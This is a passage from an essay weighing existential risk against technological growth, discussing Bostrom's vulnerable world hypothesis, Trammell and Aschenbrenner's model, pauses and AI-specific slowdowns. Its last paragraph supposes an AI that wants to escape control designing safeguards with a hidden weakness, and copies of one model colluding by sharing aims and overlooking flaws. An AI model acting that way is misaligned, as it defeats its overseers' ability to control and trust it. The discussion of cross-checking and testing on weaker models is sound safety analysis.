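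Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He proposes far stronger policing and global governance, not an end to invention. For the worst cases, this would include surveillance of everyone in real time, which could itself be a disaster because a government with that power might be impossible to remove.

A halt in technological progress would prevent people from inventing new catastrophic technologies (Bostrom's "black balls"), but it would be a poor response to one that already existed. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability can close when someone invents an affordable defence. If progress stopped after the weapon was invented but before the defence was, the world would stay vulnerable unless its institutions changed.

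### What each side assumes

Both arguments conclude that disaster is certain by assuming that a danger continues forever. A society that stands still will eventually suffer a catastrophe if its risk never falls, and one that keeps drawing from an urn with a black ball in it will eventually draw that ball. Neither result is much help in choosing what to do for the next century, when the size of each risk matters more than what it adds up to over unlimited time.

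They also measure different disasters. Bostrom counts any event that kills at least 15% of people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. The world could suffer several of these and still avoid the permanent catastrophe that Trammell and Aschenbrenner study.

The biggest disagreement is about whether danger comes from having technology or from developing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the second case. If all the risk comes from new experiments, it is safest to stop them entirely. If the experiments will happen anyway and each carries a fixed risk, speed makes no difference, just as someone forced to play six rounds of Russian roulette gains nothing by waiting between rounds. Speed matters only if running many experiments at once makes them safer or more dangerous.

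In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds that this rate is above zero whenever there is any state risk. The newsletter concludes that people should outrun risk and never wait for it to pass. That conclusion is too strong, because a rate above zero can still be much lower than today's, and a pause is very different from a permanent stop. At a state risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause would lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point. If researchers used those ten years to cut the risk of building superintelligence from 10% to 8%, the pause would reduce total risk. These figures are invented, but the comparison shows what someone would have to estimate.

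Another questionable assumption is that policy will be good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. Speeding up technology then makes a future that people might have survived unsurvivable, because new dangers arrive before the protection does. They also cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that governments now spend far less on preventing such catastrophes than even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. During the Cold War, for example, the United States built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads while it was one of the richest countries in history.

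The result also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In the main model, the planner reduces risk fast enough for permanent survival to be possible only if doubling consumption more than halves the value of an extra dollar. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar threshold in a model of a world run by AI, where faster growth increases the risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than the threshold rate, its planner will accept very little of that risk however fast the economy would grow, but if it falls more slowly, the planner will accept much more, especially when growth is fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that the value falls faster than the threshold rate for real people, but that evidence comes from everyday economic choices, not from choices about human extinction.

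Perhaps the weakest assumption is that the danger stays constant once technology stops advancing. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a commentary on Aschenbrenner's early version, suggests that a civilisation could safely know how to make nuclear weapons if it never built them. If that is right, people could keep reducing the danger by dismantling weapons and improving their institutions. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and fell by 2% a year without any new technology, the total risk over all future time would be about 5%. The yearly risk could not fall to zero, since natural dangers would remain, but the odds of survival would still be far better than in the simplest model, in which catastrophe is certain.

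Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that technology improves without limit, but if it has a ceiling, progress must eventually stop, and civilisation would then have to live with whatever risk remained. The practical choice is therefore where to stop. A plateau is much safer once people can detect comets early, block pandemics and control their AI systems than just after they have learned how to make new weapons.

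### What has to stop

If individual AI systems levelled off at about human ability but other progress continued, most of these dangers would not stay beyond human reach. Chan and colleagues estimated that one company's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. A thousandth of that capacity would equal 20,000 researchers, probably many times the number who now work on defending Earth from asteroids and comets. The AI systems could search telescope images for faint moving objects, design interceptors and simulate thousands of collisions. People would still have to build and launch the spacecraft, but could do so without waiting for better AI.

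Dealing with most of the threats doesn't seem to require a new basic concept either. Stopping a comet requires delivering a lot of energy to the right place, and surviving a supervolcanic eruption requires enough food. Even if the abstraction barrier exists, AI could work on both problems by recombining what people already know. It would help less with nuclear disarmament because, although it could design better ways to inspect a rival's weapons, governments would still have to let the inspectors in.

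The same researchers could also design weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers that could follow. At a state risk of 0.1% a year, people would face a risk of about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a hundred. Compressing the century into a decade would therefore cut this risk by about 8.5 percentage points. But people would also face a century's step risks in a tenth of the time. If the rush increased the total step risk by more than 8.5 percentage points, the faster century would be more dangerous.

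A slowdown limited to AI research would delay the step to superintelligence and give people longer to learn how to control it, while other research continued to reduce the state risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar point about biology, where supporting vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. But one discovery often serves both purposes. For example, a method for predicting how a virus will mutate helps both vaccine makers and people who want a virus to evade vaccines.

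If all technology stopped advancing, people would have only the means in the middle column of the table. If governments paid for them, those means could protect people from most asteroids and help them survive a supervolcano or a pandemic. People would have no new defense against a large comet found too late, or against an AI that their safeguards failed to contain.

Human-level AI researchers might find a better way to control AI, but people would have to trust them to do it. An AI that wanted to escape control could design safeguards with a weakness it could exploit. People could have separate systems check one another's work and could test the safeguards on weaker models first. These precautions would work less well if all the systems were copies of one model, because the copies might share the same aims and overlook the same flaws.
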